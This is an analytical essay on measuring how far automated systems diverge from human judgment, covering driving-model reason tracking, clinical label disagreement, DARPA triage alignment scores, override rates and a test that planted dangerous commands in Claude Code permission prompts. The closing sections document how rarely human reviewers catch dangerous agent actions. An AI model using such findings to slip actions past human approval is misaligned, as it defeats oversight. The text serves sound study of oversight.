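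*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2023) treats tracking as a matter of degree, which makes a score conceivable. However, the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons. A system could ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it tracked the reasons of its designers or of legislators. It could also pursue bad goals while under such control. Anyone who wants to calculate a tracking score must first make a moral and political decision about whose reasons are relevant.

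Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have proposed a partial answer, which Kozlovski (2025) describes and criticizes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. They rank reasons by how near they lie to the vehicle's behavior. A driver's wish to take the wheel now is a proximal reason, and a general concern for safety is a more distal one. They suggest that the vehicle should act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive herself home and the car hands her the wheel. A few minutes later it detects that she isn't slowing down for an obstruction and takes back control.

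The rule works well for Lucy, but it always gives priority to the more distal reason, however weak that reason is in the circumstances. Suppose a car is following a slow cyclist on an empty road where the markings prohibit overtaking. If the legislature's reasons for the marking count as more distal than the driver's wish to get to work, the car has to stay behind the cyclist for as long as the marking lasts, which many people would think absurd after ten minutes.

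Kozlovski's objection is more general. Reasons often do not determine a single best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinetist may find that neither is better, but that the two are not equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and for most people it would not. Giving every reason a numerical proximity would force an answer, but this assumes that all reasons can be measured on one scale. If they cannot, a machine and a person can respond to the same reasons and still choose differently, so the measured gap between them is not evidence that the machine failed to track a reason.

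### A score for overtaking a cyclist

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, accept the assumption of a single scale and build a score on it. Their case comes from a video in which a Tesla in self-driving mode stayed behind a cyclist while a human driver overtook, although the road had double solid yellow lines, which prohibit overtaking. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

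Three people have a stake in the choice: a policymaker, the car's driver and the cyclist. The score for each possible route is

score = balance × Σ (person's weight × person's satisfaction)

summed over the three people, whose weights add up to 1. The balance term lowers the score when the weights are unequal. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and the simulation calculates it at every moment of the maneuver and then takes the average. The formula allows each person several reasons, but here each has one function:

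- The policymaker wants the car to obey the lane markings. Satisfaction is 1 while the car keeps to its side and e^(−0.2x) when it is x meters over the line. That is 0.82 at one meter and 0.55 at three.
- The driver wants to save time. Satisfaction is 1 until the car has followed the cyclist for longer than the driver's patience lasts. After that it is e^(−0.2t), where t is the number of extra seconds, so it falls to 0.37 after five of them.
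- The cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car behind for long. Satisfaction is the product of two factors, which fall at the same rate of 0.2 for each meter that the car is too close and for each second that it has followed too long.

With weights of one third each, the narrowest overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is uncomfortable for a measure of ethical alignment, because the narrowest overtake breaks the law and passes closest to the most vulnerable person on the road. Suryana and colleagues say that the framework is not an endorsement of breaking traffic rules and only makes the conflict visible.

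An invented example shows how the weights decide the outcome. Suppose staying behind the cyclist gives the policymaker a satisfaction of 1, the driver 0.4 and the cyclist 0.5, while a narrow overtake gives them 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7. With equal weights, overtaking scores 0.85 and staying behind scores 0.63, because the driver and the cyclist both dislike being stuck in a slow procession and their combined preference outweighs the policymaker's concern for the law. If the driver and the cyclist share the remaining weight equally, staying behind wins only when the policymaker has more than about 79% of the total.

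But the weights are only part of the explanation, because the satisfaction functions also contain weights. One extra second of waiting lowers the driver's satisfaction as much as one extra meter over the line lowers the policymaker's, and this equivalence comes from no traffic law or ethical theory. Even a car that is 3.5 meters over the line, the full width of a lane, leaves the policymaker's satisfaction at about 0.5, whereas ten seconds of excess waiting reduces the driver's to 0.14. Because the policymaker's satisfaction can never fall very low, equal weights do not give the three people equal influence.

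Averaging over time has a similar effect. If a maneuver lasts 20 seconds and the car passes dangerously close to the cyclist for half a second, that half second can lower the cyclist's average by at most 0.025, but a cyclist would probably judge the maneuver by its worst moment. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the policymaker's function, which is that a police officer may regard compliance as all or nothing.

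The balance term is there to stop the designers of a car from ignoring anyone:

balance = (1 − typical deviation from equal weights / √(sum of squared equal weights)) × (smallest weight / equal weight)

The typical deviation is the square root of the average squared difference. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is 0.189. Dividing by 0.577 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.673, and multiplying by 0.2/0.333, or 0.6, gives a balance of 0.40. The paper prints 0.487, which is the result without dividing by 0.577.

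Neither the slip nor the balance term affects which route wins. The balance term depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four routes by the same number. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 1%, every score falls close to zero, but the car still picks the route that the other two prefer. The ranking disappears only when a weight is exactly zero, because every route then scores zero.

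The balance term makes scores hard to compare with a fixed cutoff. In the simulation, the car starts comparing new routes when its score falls below 0.7. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a route that satisfied everyone perfectly would score only 0.40, so a regulator who used 0.7 as a pass mark would fail every route.

The method represents human judgment with a set of formulas for what policymakers, drivers and cyclists would want, but no real people judged the routes. DARPA's alignment score, by contrast, starts from one person's decision-making tendencies. The method is therefore better at exposing trade-offs than at measuring the gap. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use it when approving a new type of vehicle, without seeing the manufacturer's code, and could work backward from the car's choices to the weights that would produce them. The second use is more promising.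 If a manufacturer's cars overtook in ways that make sense only if the cyclist hardly counts, a regulator could ask for an explanation, though the inference would still depend on the shape of the curves.

### Do reasons change what a model decides?

The trajectory score assumes that the evaluator can list the possible routes and calculate how well each one serves each person. Researchers are also testing language models that take images as drivers. These models produce a decision and a fluent explanation without exposing the steps in between. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) test them from the outside, using the counterfactual idea behind tracking. They give a model the same traffic scene with and without a list of human reasons, then change the scene to see how this affects the decision.

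The reasons and the reference judgment both come from interviews. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 academics and six from industry, and sorted their answers into 13 categories, such as safety, efficiency, fairness and compliance with rules. Several specialists considered the law a strict moral baseline, while one regarded traffic rules as guidelines that safety or fairness could override. The specialists also watched a video of a car stuck behind a cyclist, with an empty opposite lane and a passenger who had to get to a meeting. According to CARE-Drive, a clear majority recommended overtaking.

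The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all now well out of date. Each saw a simulated view from the driver's seat and a written description of the scene, and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Without the list of reasons, no model overtook in any of its 30 runs, whatever the style of prompt. With the list, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step or to work through the benefits and risks of each option. Mini overtook in at most 28 runs and nano in at most 11.

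Since the list was the only difference between the prompts, it must have caused the change, but it is less clear which part of the list did so. Whenever the list appeared, it included all 13 reasons, together with principles for weighing legality against the others once physical safety was assured. A model that had treated the yellow lines as absolute might simply have responded to the suggestion that they could sometimes be crossed. CARE-Drive's abstract describes testing whether reasons causally influence decisions, but its discussion section explicitly disclaims causal claims about reasons. Dropping one reason at a time, or adding an irrelevant one, would help show whether the model was responding to the list's content.

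The next step was to vary the scene and the permitted length of the explanation. These are GPT-4.1's overtaking rates when the prompt told it to work through both options:

| Scene | Explanation of any length | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Vehicle waiting behind | 40% | 3% |

In the left-hand column, the model overtook more often when a vehicle was coming toward it than when the road was empty. Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as strong alignment with the experts, which is partly why they chose this prompt for the rest of the experiment. But the opposite lane in the experts' video was empty, so their recommendation to overtake doesn't apply to a scene with oncoming traffic, and it would be at least as natural to read the 93% as a warning.

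When the model had to answer briefly, it overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind when there was oncoming traffic, as most people would want. The brief answers also took about 4 to 6 seconds on average to generate, while the long ones took 17 to 20, too slow for a driver with an 8.5-second gap in traffic.

The largest test used only the scene with oncoming traffic. It combined five times to collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, with three lengths of time already spent behind the cyclist, and varied whether a vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry and whether the explanation had to be short. This makes 120 combinations, each with 30 runs. A logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of overtaking, then gave these results, starting from a situation in which the model overtakes 12.4% of the time:

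| Change | Predicted overtaking rate |
|---|---|
| Longest time to collision instead of the shortest | 74.3% |
| Vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Longest time behind the cyclist instead of the shortest | 11.9% (not significant) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model's response to time to collision is encouraging, since a larger gap in traffic is a good reason to overtake. Its response to a passenger in a hurry surprised Suryana and colleagues, because human drivers under time pressure tend to take more risks. Whether this counts against the model depends on the standard it is compared with, since a model that became more careful when its passenger was impatient would not drive as people do, but might come closer to how they should drive.

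Time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect. This result matters more, because the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's delay are the main reasons for overtaking. However, the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The waits were 12, 18 and 24 seconds, and CARE-Drive sets the threshold for the cyclist's discomfort at 10 seconds, so the test included no wait short enough for the cyclist to be comfortable.

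The most troubling result is the effect of explanation length, which should have no bearing on whether to overtake a cyclist. Going from the shortest to the longest time to collision multiplied the odds of overtaking by 20, but asking for a short explanation had a larger effect, dividing them by about 66. With the longest time to collision and nobody waiting behind, the fitted model predicts that GPT-4.1 overtakes 74% of the time with no limit on the length of its explanation and 4% of the time if it has to be brief.

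Suryana and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model shows "context-sensitive reason-responsiveness", though unevenly. Their results support that for time to collision, but a system whose decision depends this heavily on how much it is allowed to write is a poor example of tracking. The experiment is valuable partly because its design could reveal this dependence. A benefits agency could copy the design by changing one fact in a claim at a time, some relevant and some irrelevant, and recording which changes alter the software's decision and which alter the caseworker's.

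### Do drivers feel in control?

People who use a machine can also report whether it seems to respond to them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports match sensor data. If they matched, a car could estimate from its steering data alone whether its driver was in meaningful control.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from one Dutch university, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorized steering wheel. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a two-way road and steered itself past slower traffic. In every automated trial, it eventually failed without warning and steered toward a motorcyclist, so the participant had to prevent the crash.

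Each participant drove four trials in each of two modes. Under shared control, the person and the automation both pushed on the wheel constantly. Under traded control, the automation let go when the person pushed hard enough and gradually took over again about a second after they stopped.

After each trial, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Most of the statements came from four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from the tracking and tracing conditions:

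- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it may operate.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the task.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- The machine's actions are linked to people who are aware of their responsibility for them.

The questionnaire skipped the domain, which was the same in both modes, and added questions on safety and trust.

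George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the ratings and the driving data, and confirmed one. The more the participant and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the participant felt that the car understood them. With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce an average of 0.75 significant results, but this link is strong enough (p = 0.001) to survive a correction for multiple tests. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed modest effects among the other 14.

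One of the failures was a significant link in the wrong direction. Participants who reacted later to the failure reported more control. George and colleagues suggest that a driver who reacts early needs only a small steering correction and barely notices it, while one who reacts late has to turn the wheel sharply and feels strongly in control. The link is weaker (p = 0.014) and would not remain significant after the same statistical correction. If it is real, a regulator who relied on drivers' ratings would rate the most dangerous moments highest.

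The automation in the experiment followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to drivers, so it did not understand any of them. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore improve its rating by making the wheel easier to turn, without making the car respond to any additional reasons. The tracking condition is about what the system does, and a driver's impression is weak evidence of that.

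Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. They had been told beforehand to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even for a system that failed silently. This is a reason to worry about using felt responsibility to decide who is to blame for a crash.

A better test is whether the person can prevent the harm. Participants reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner under shared control than under traded control, but the study defined a reaction differently in each mode, which may explain some of the difference. The smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist is a cleaner comparison because it depends only on the two vehicles' positions and movements. It was about a third of a standard deviation longer under shared control.

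## Whose judgment is the reference when experts disagree?

A machine can match one expert closely and another badly, so the size of the gap depends on whose decisions serve as the reference. In the CARE-Drive experiment, the reference was what most of the specialists recommended, so the comparison left out the minority's recommendations. Experts also disagree about decisions they make every day.

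Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied eleven intensive-care consultants at a hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant used the same 60 patient records to rate how ill the patients were, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The records gave six items that consultants regularly use, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. Agreement among the consultants was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.383.

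The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from an outside dataset. The average kappa between two classifiers was 0.255, and the worst pair agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Each classifier was trained on only sixty records, so the classifiers may have disagreed more than the consultants themselves would have. Still, a hospital using one of these classifiers would get quite different ratings depending on which consultant supplied the labels.

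Experts also disagree outside intensive care. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was 0.399 among five emergency specialists who read the same heart traces and 0.086 among five trainee doctors.

Majority voting, a common remedy for disagreement, worked badly in Glasgow. A classifier trained on the majority's ratings got 25% of the outside cases right, while one trained on the majority ratings of a selected group got 44%. A rating counted as right if it was an A for a patient who left intensive care alive within the hour, or an E for one who died within the hour.

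Sylolypavan and colleagues selected the group by consistency. They tested how well each classifier could reproduce the ratings of the consultant who had trained it, and kept the consultants whose classifiers scored above 0.7 out of 1. They attribute the majority's poor result to noise from the other consultants' ratings, which they say followed no pattern a classifier could easily learn.

This is plausible, but consistency is a weak reason to prefer an expert. A consultant who rated every patient B would be perfectly consistent but useless. The most consistent consultants included the two whose classifiers correctly identified the most discharges, so the selected group may have done better partly because its members gave A ratings more readily. The 44% result is also poor, because a coin toss between A and E would have been right in about half the cases.

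The selected group's advantage also depended on the scoring. When the researchers used five hours of readings for each patient and counted middling ratings as predictions of discharge, the advantage was slight, and consultants with more consistent ratings tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.51). The study is good evidence that the choice of panel matters, but much weaker evidence for this way of choosing one. The researchers could not test whether senior consultants were better, because the ratings were anonymous.

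### Subtracting a clinician's rating from a machine's score

This kind of disagreement is easy to miss when only one clinician rates each patient. *Evaluating Equity in AI-Supported Functional Assessment* (2026) compares an AI system's scores with therapists' ratings of how well stroke patients move. According to *On Agreeing with AI*, a critique published in a newsletter on program evaluation, ninety patients reached, stood up from a chair and walked while body sensors and a depth camera recorded them. Ninety-six physical and occupational therapists rated the performances. The researchers rescaled the machine's measurements to the therapists' range, subtracted the therapist's rating from the machine's score, and called the result the discrepancy.

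The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give every patient the same score and falls as the raters' differences grow relative to the differences between patients. It ranged from 0.68 for leg symmetry to 0.79 for speed. On average, the machine scored patients about 1.8 to 2.9 points higher than the therapists did, depending on the measure. The minimal detectable change, the smallest change in one patient's score too large to attribute to measurement error, was between 10.7 and 13.6 points.

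An average over 90 patients can reliably show a two-point difference between the machine and the therapists, even if that difference is too small to matter for any one patient. But a small average difference doesn't show that they agree about individual patients, because large differences in opposite directions cancel out.

The main criticism in *On Agreeing with AI* is that the discrepancy score makes the therapist right by definition, because it measures only how far the machine's rating is from the therapist's. The study has no third measurement to compare both ratings with, such as how well the patient manages at home, and reversing the subtraction would only change the score's sign. The discrepancies were larger for older patients, for example, but the study can't show whether the machine was overrating these patients or the therapists were underrating them.

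The reference also varied from one therapist to another. The intraclass correlation with the machine was 0.77 for more experienced therapists and 0.68 for less experienced ones. A hospital could therefore narrow its measured gap by having experienced staff do the comparison, without changing the software.

Rescaling also makes a patient's discrepancy depend on the slowest and fastest patients in the study, because the researchers set the machine's lowest and highest measurements equal to the ends of the therapists' scale. Suppose the slowest patient walks at 0.2 meters per second and the fastest at 1.2. A patient who walks at 0.7 is halfway between them and gets 50 out of 100. If her therapist gives her 55, the discrepancy is −5. If another patient who walks at 1.7 then joins the study, the first patient's score falls to 33 and her discrepancy becomes −22, although her walking, her therapist's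 score and the sensors have not changed.

If the researchers had instead matched the average and spread of the machine's scores to the therapists', as developers of essay-scoring engines can, the average difference would have been zero, and the machine would no longer have appeared to score patients higher. The published figures are also hard to interpret because, as *On Agreeing with AI* points out, they include a detectable change of 13.6 points, which is impossible on the 0-to-10 scale the therapists supposedly used.

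### Four possible references

Suppose that ten caseworkers decide the same 100 benefits claims, all from people who quit a job to care for a sick relative. Six of the caseworkers approve every claim and four, including Ana, reject every claim. The agency is considering two pieces of software. One approves all of these claims, and the other approves each claim with a probability of 60%. The measured gap depends on the reference:

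| Reference | Software that always approves | Software that approves 60% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 60% |
| Majority of all ten | 0% | 40% |
| Majority of the three most senior, two of whom reject | 100% | 60% |
| Spread of all ten answers | 40% | 0% |

The first three rows give expected disagreement rates. The last row gives the difference between the software's chance of approving each claim and the share of caseworkers who would approve it.

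Ana is the natural reference if she is handing over her own decisions and will answer for them. A majority suits an agency that wants a single policy, though it treats a six-to-four split like a unanimous decision. A selected panel can exclude careless people, but whoever chooses the members may also determine the answer, so the agency should fix the selection criteria before anyone sees the decisions.

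The full spread of caseworkers' judgments keeps the most information, but software that copied it would decide identical claims at random. Claimants already face some of this randomness when the office assigns their files to Ana or to a colleague, but that hardly justifies building it into the software. The agency would do better to use the spread to find the kinds of claim that divide caseworkers, so that it can settle its policy on them or send them to a person.

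Some researchers avoid the choice by leaving out the disputed cases. In *A methodology for integrating AI into embodied human intelligence*, five clinicians rated arm exercises by 105 stroke survivors. Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) was 0.75 for whole exercises but below 0.6 for finer features of movement quality. Where the clinicians agreed, the automated ratings matched theirs about 91% of the time at both levels. A reader who saw only the 91% would not learn that movement quality was much harder to judge.

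### Firm answers to questions that divide people

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the full spread of human answers. The models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in scenarios that earlier researchers had put to people. In one set of 14 choices, which each model went through 60 times, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17% of people's answers were minority choices, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers, depending on the model.

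This comparison may seem unfair, because one person who answered the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed system is a single model answering repeatedly, so patients would face its spread of answers. This is a good reply if the model replaces many decision-makers. A patient whom most doctors would pass over still has some chance of a kidney when many doctors decide, but she may have almost none if one model decides everywhere.

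The models also chose a coin flip, the option for expressing indecision, much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

In scenarios where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. In scenarios earlier researchers had designed to be controversial, most models often favored the patient most people did not. Some models rigidly followed a single consideration. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people would sometimes choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had a serious health condition. A test with only easy cases would have missed these differences.

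Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting the same people's other decisions rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also made a definite choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A regulator who checked only how often a model flipped the coin could easily miss that it often did so for different patients than people did.

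The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Showing a model a few of someone's choices did not enable it to recover that person's preferences, which is relevant to using a single person as the reference.

### Matching an algorithm to one person

DARPA's In the Moment program is the largest attempt to solve this problem. It is developing the alignment score for decisions such as battlefield triage. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the program description, which calls for algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning they would decide without a person overseeing them.

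The program describes a person by a few attributes that affect difficult decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list the four used in the test with military medics:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritizes patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritizes patients who are close to the medic's own military unit.
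- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger during triage.
- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Other experiments in the program used different attributes, such as the priority that a medic gives to saving the largest number of lives.

Researchers assess a person by presenting short scenarios, each with a hard choice designed to bring out one attribute. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario with two casualties and five courses of action. A medic who wants to save as many lives as possible favors casualties who are likely to survive, while one who scores low on this attribute treats the most critical first.

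The researchers then have to make an algorithm behave like that person. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* by using a language model's prompt to describe an attribute and how someone high or low on it behaves. To steer a model toward high fairness, for example, they ran it five times with the high description and five times with the low one. Each time an answer came up, it gained weight under the high description or lost weight under the low one. The best model matched the target in about 85% of its choices, up from about 50% without steering.

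That model, Llama 2, is now very old, but steering remains uneven in newer ones. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), models given a target in the prompt had trouble reaching low values of an attribute because they leaned toward high ones by default. Scoring each possible answer on the attribute and picking the one closest to the target reduced this bias. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested steering on 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases. Claude models moved in the requested direction, but generally not as far as instructed.

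### How the program computes alignment

The program's papers use the term "alignment" for several different calculations. Hu and colleagues calculate the share of choices that match a high or low target. Their reference is the researcher who wrote the scenario and labeled its answers, rather than a medic. Smith and colleagues give a decision-maker 1 for making the same choice as the participant and 0 for the opposite choice. For the test with medics, McVay and colleagues define the score only as the relationship between a person's decisions in the assessment and the AI decisions that the person saw, and they give no formula.

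Cohn and colleagues explain their method in more detail. They give each of a person's choices a value on the attribute, then smooth these values into a curve that shows how often the person leans each way. They do the same for the algorithm and compare the two curves using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(average of P and Q) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

P and Q are the two distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. For a choice among separate options, H = −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the probability of each option. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

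Suppose, as a simplified example, that a medic has two options in each scenario and chooses to save the most lives in 80% of them. The divergence from a system that does so in 90% of scenarios is 0.014, and from one that does so in 20% it is 0.28. If alignment were 1 minus the divergence, the second system would score 0.72, although its tendency is the opposite of the medic's. An officer told that a system was "72% aligned" would probably expect it to match the medic more closely than that.

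The divergence can miss disagreements about individual cases, as can the Wasserstein distance computed over a whole caseload. If a medic and a system each chose to save the most lives in half of the scenarios, the divergence would be 0, even if they never made that choice in the same scenario.

The profiles may be imprecise. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would need 30 to 50 choices from each person. They used about 12 for each attribute in one experiment and six in the next, and relied on smoothing to fill in the rest.

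In the first of these experiments, which had 32 participants with medical backgrounds, alignment did not significantly predict trust on either attribute tested. In the second, after the researchers revised the scenarios, alignment predicted trust for saving the most lives but not for patients' quality of life after treatment. They then developed a new way of scoring people, which compares each person's answers with those of a larger group, and applied it to the same data. Alignment now predicted trust on both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but trying another method after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so it needs testing on new participants.

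### Do people trust a system that decides as they would?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. After the assessment, the researchers picked the algorithm settings closest to and furthest from each participant. Participants then saw triage decisions from an aligned, a misaligned and a baseline system, and rated their trust in each.

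Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the systems were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust in both cases. Alignment may matter even less in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included systems as unlike the participant as possible, and differences between real products would probably be smaller.

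However, when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because trust ratings vary for many reasons, including how generously each person rates, and a direct choice removes much of this variation. A slight preference can therefore produce a large majority if most people share it. But participants couldn't reject both systems, so the 85% doesn't show how many would rather have made the decision themselves.

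Smith and colleagues ran a pilot with 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant made triage decisions, then saw a hypothetical decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 among participants from Amazon's crowd-work site and 0.15 among those from Reddit. In a regression, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Some participants also saw explanations for the decisions. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the decision, but none of the effects of explanations in the regression was statistically significant.

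Britain has run similar trials. Langford, writing in the UK Defence Journal, reports that scientists from the UK's defense laboratory and DARPA tested military personnel in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at RAF Brize Norton. An AI system acted as the lead medic in simulated mass-casualty events, and the researchers set it either to match or to diverge from each participant's priorities. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. According to Langford, the researchers were still analyzing the results.

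The British participants learned only afterward that the lead medic was an AI. Cohn and colleagues likewise did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was a person or a machine. Hiding this is a sensible way to separate the effect of alignment from people's general attitudes to AI, but it measures trust in an anonymous medic, whom participants might reasonably assume to be a trained human. A medic who would delegate a decision to such a colleague might refuse to delegate it to software, so these experiments can't establish how much authority people would knowingly give a machine.

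### Is it wise to delegate to a system like oneself?

Even if medics did knowingly delegate to aligned systems, this would not show that they were right to do so. People in these experiments tended to trust a decision-maker who made the choices they would have made, so a medic with poor judgment would presumably trust a system that made the same poor choices.

The problem is clearest with the affiliation attribute. Suppose a medic tends to treat soldiers from her own unit first. A system that copies this tendency gets a high alignment score, and she is more willing to delegate to it, but a more severely wounded soldier from another unit waits longer. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so raising the alignment score here would make the system's decisions less lawful.

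Moral merit raises a similar difficulty. *ALIGN* (2025), which demonstrates software for aligning language models, includes a triage scenario with a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief has the more serious injuries, and the baseline system prioritizes him. When the software is set to reward moral merit, it prioritizes the other person. Many people would sympathize with that choice, but the thief would have good reason to object to a medic's moral opinions deciding when he is treated.

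The personal safety attribute doesn't transfer easily to software. A medic who stays behind cover during shooting may be making a reasonable decision about her own life. Software that copies her caution has no life of its own to protect. If it is directing people, their safety is relevant rather than hers.

A serious counterargument is that an unaligned system has priorities too. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, the models' default priorities in triage varied substantially, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them. A medic's known preferences might well be better than the unknown preferences of whichever model the army bought. Turek also describes the program's aim as alignment with "trusted humans", so an institution could choose whose tendencies to copy. In the test with military medics, however, the aligned system copied each participant, and the result measured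 whether participants liked the system.

An army could keep much of the benefit by deciding in advance which attributes a medic may set. Competent medics can reasonably differ on whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones, so it makes sense to match the medic's own preference there. The army could fix preference for one's own unit at zero for everyone, no matter how much that lowered some medics' alignment scores.

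## What does a low override rate show?

A medic or caseworker who works alongside an automated system can usually overrule it, and the software can count how often that happens. The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations or actions that people override. It is the easiest measure of the gap to collect because the log already contains both the system's recommendation and the final decision, so nobody has to recruit a panel or decide a case twice.

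The override rate is also the hardest measure to interpret. If caseworkers cancel only 1% of fraud flags, the flags may be excellent. But the caseworkers may also trust the software too much, or they may have to review 1,000 flags in an eight-hour day, or about 29 seconds each. An employer that limits overrides would also see a low rate, whatever its staff thought of the flags.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

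Suppose software recommends approving or rejecting each of 1,000 claims, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 50. Dan picks his 50 at random, so he can expect to catch two or three errors. Eva reads the files and catches 40 of the errors.

| | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, out of 950 | 47.5 | 10 |
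| Wrong decisions after review | 95 | 20 |

With no reviewer, 50 decisions would be wrong. Dan nearly doubles that number by overriding correct recommendations. An agency that looked only at the override rate would see no difference between Dan and Eva.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two reviewers. It needs two numbers for each. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The usual measure of how well someone tells errors from correct recommendations is

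d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Dan's hit rate and false alarm rate are both 5%, so his d′ is 0. Eva's are 80% and about 1%, so her d′ is about 3.1.

The theory also separates a reviewer's ability from her willingness to act on it. Suppose Eva's manager starts requiring a two-page justification for every override. She now overrides only the 12 most blatant errors and almost never overrides a correct recommendation. Her override rate falls from 5% to 1.2% and she misses 38 errors, but her d′ stays about the same. Shortening the required justification might help a lot, whereas training her to spot errors would waste money.

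If an agency knows from another source how often the machine is wrong, a low override rate limits how many of those errors reviewers could have caught, because they can't catch more errors than they make overrides. For example, if a later audit finds that 5% of recommendations were wrong and reviewers overrode 1%, they caught at most a fifth of the errors, and possibly none.

### Planting known errors

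To find a reviewer's hit rate, an agency needs cases where it already knows the machine is wrong. It can make them by taking, say, 50 claims it has thoroughly verified, attaching false fraud flags, and mixing them into the reviewer's ordinary work. If Eva cancels 40 of these flags, her true hit rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The agency also has to include flags it knows are right, since a reviewer who canceled every flag would catch all the planted errors. And it has to stop the planted cases before any claimant gets a letter about them.

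Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Claude Code is a tool in which an AI model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before acting. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage.

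The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of those early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although some of the drop may occur because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts.

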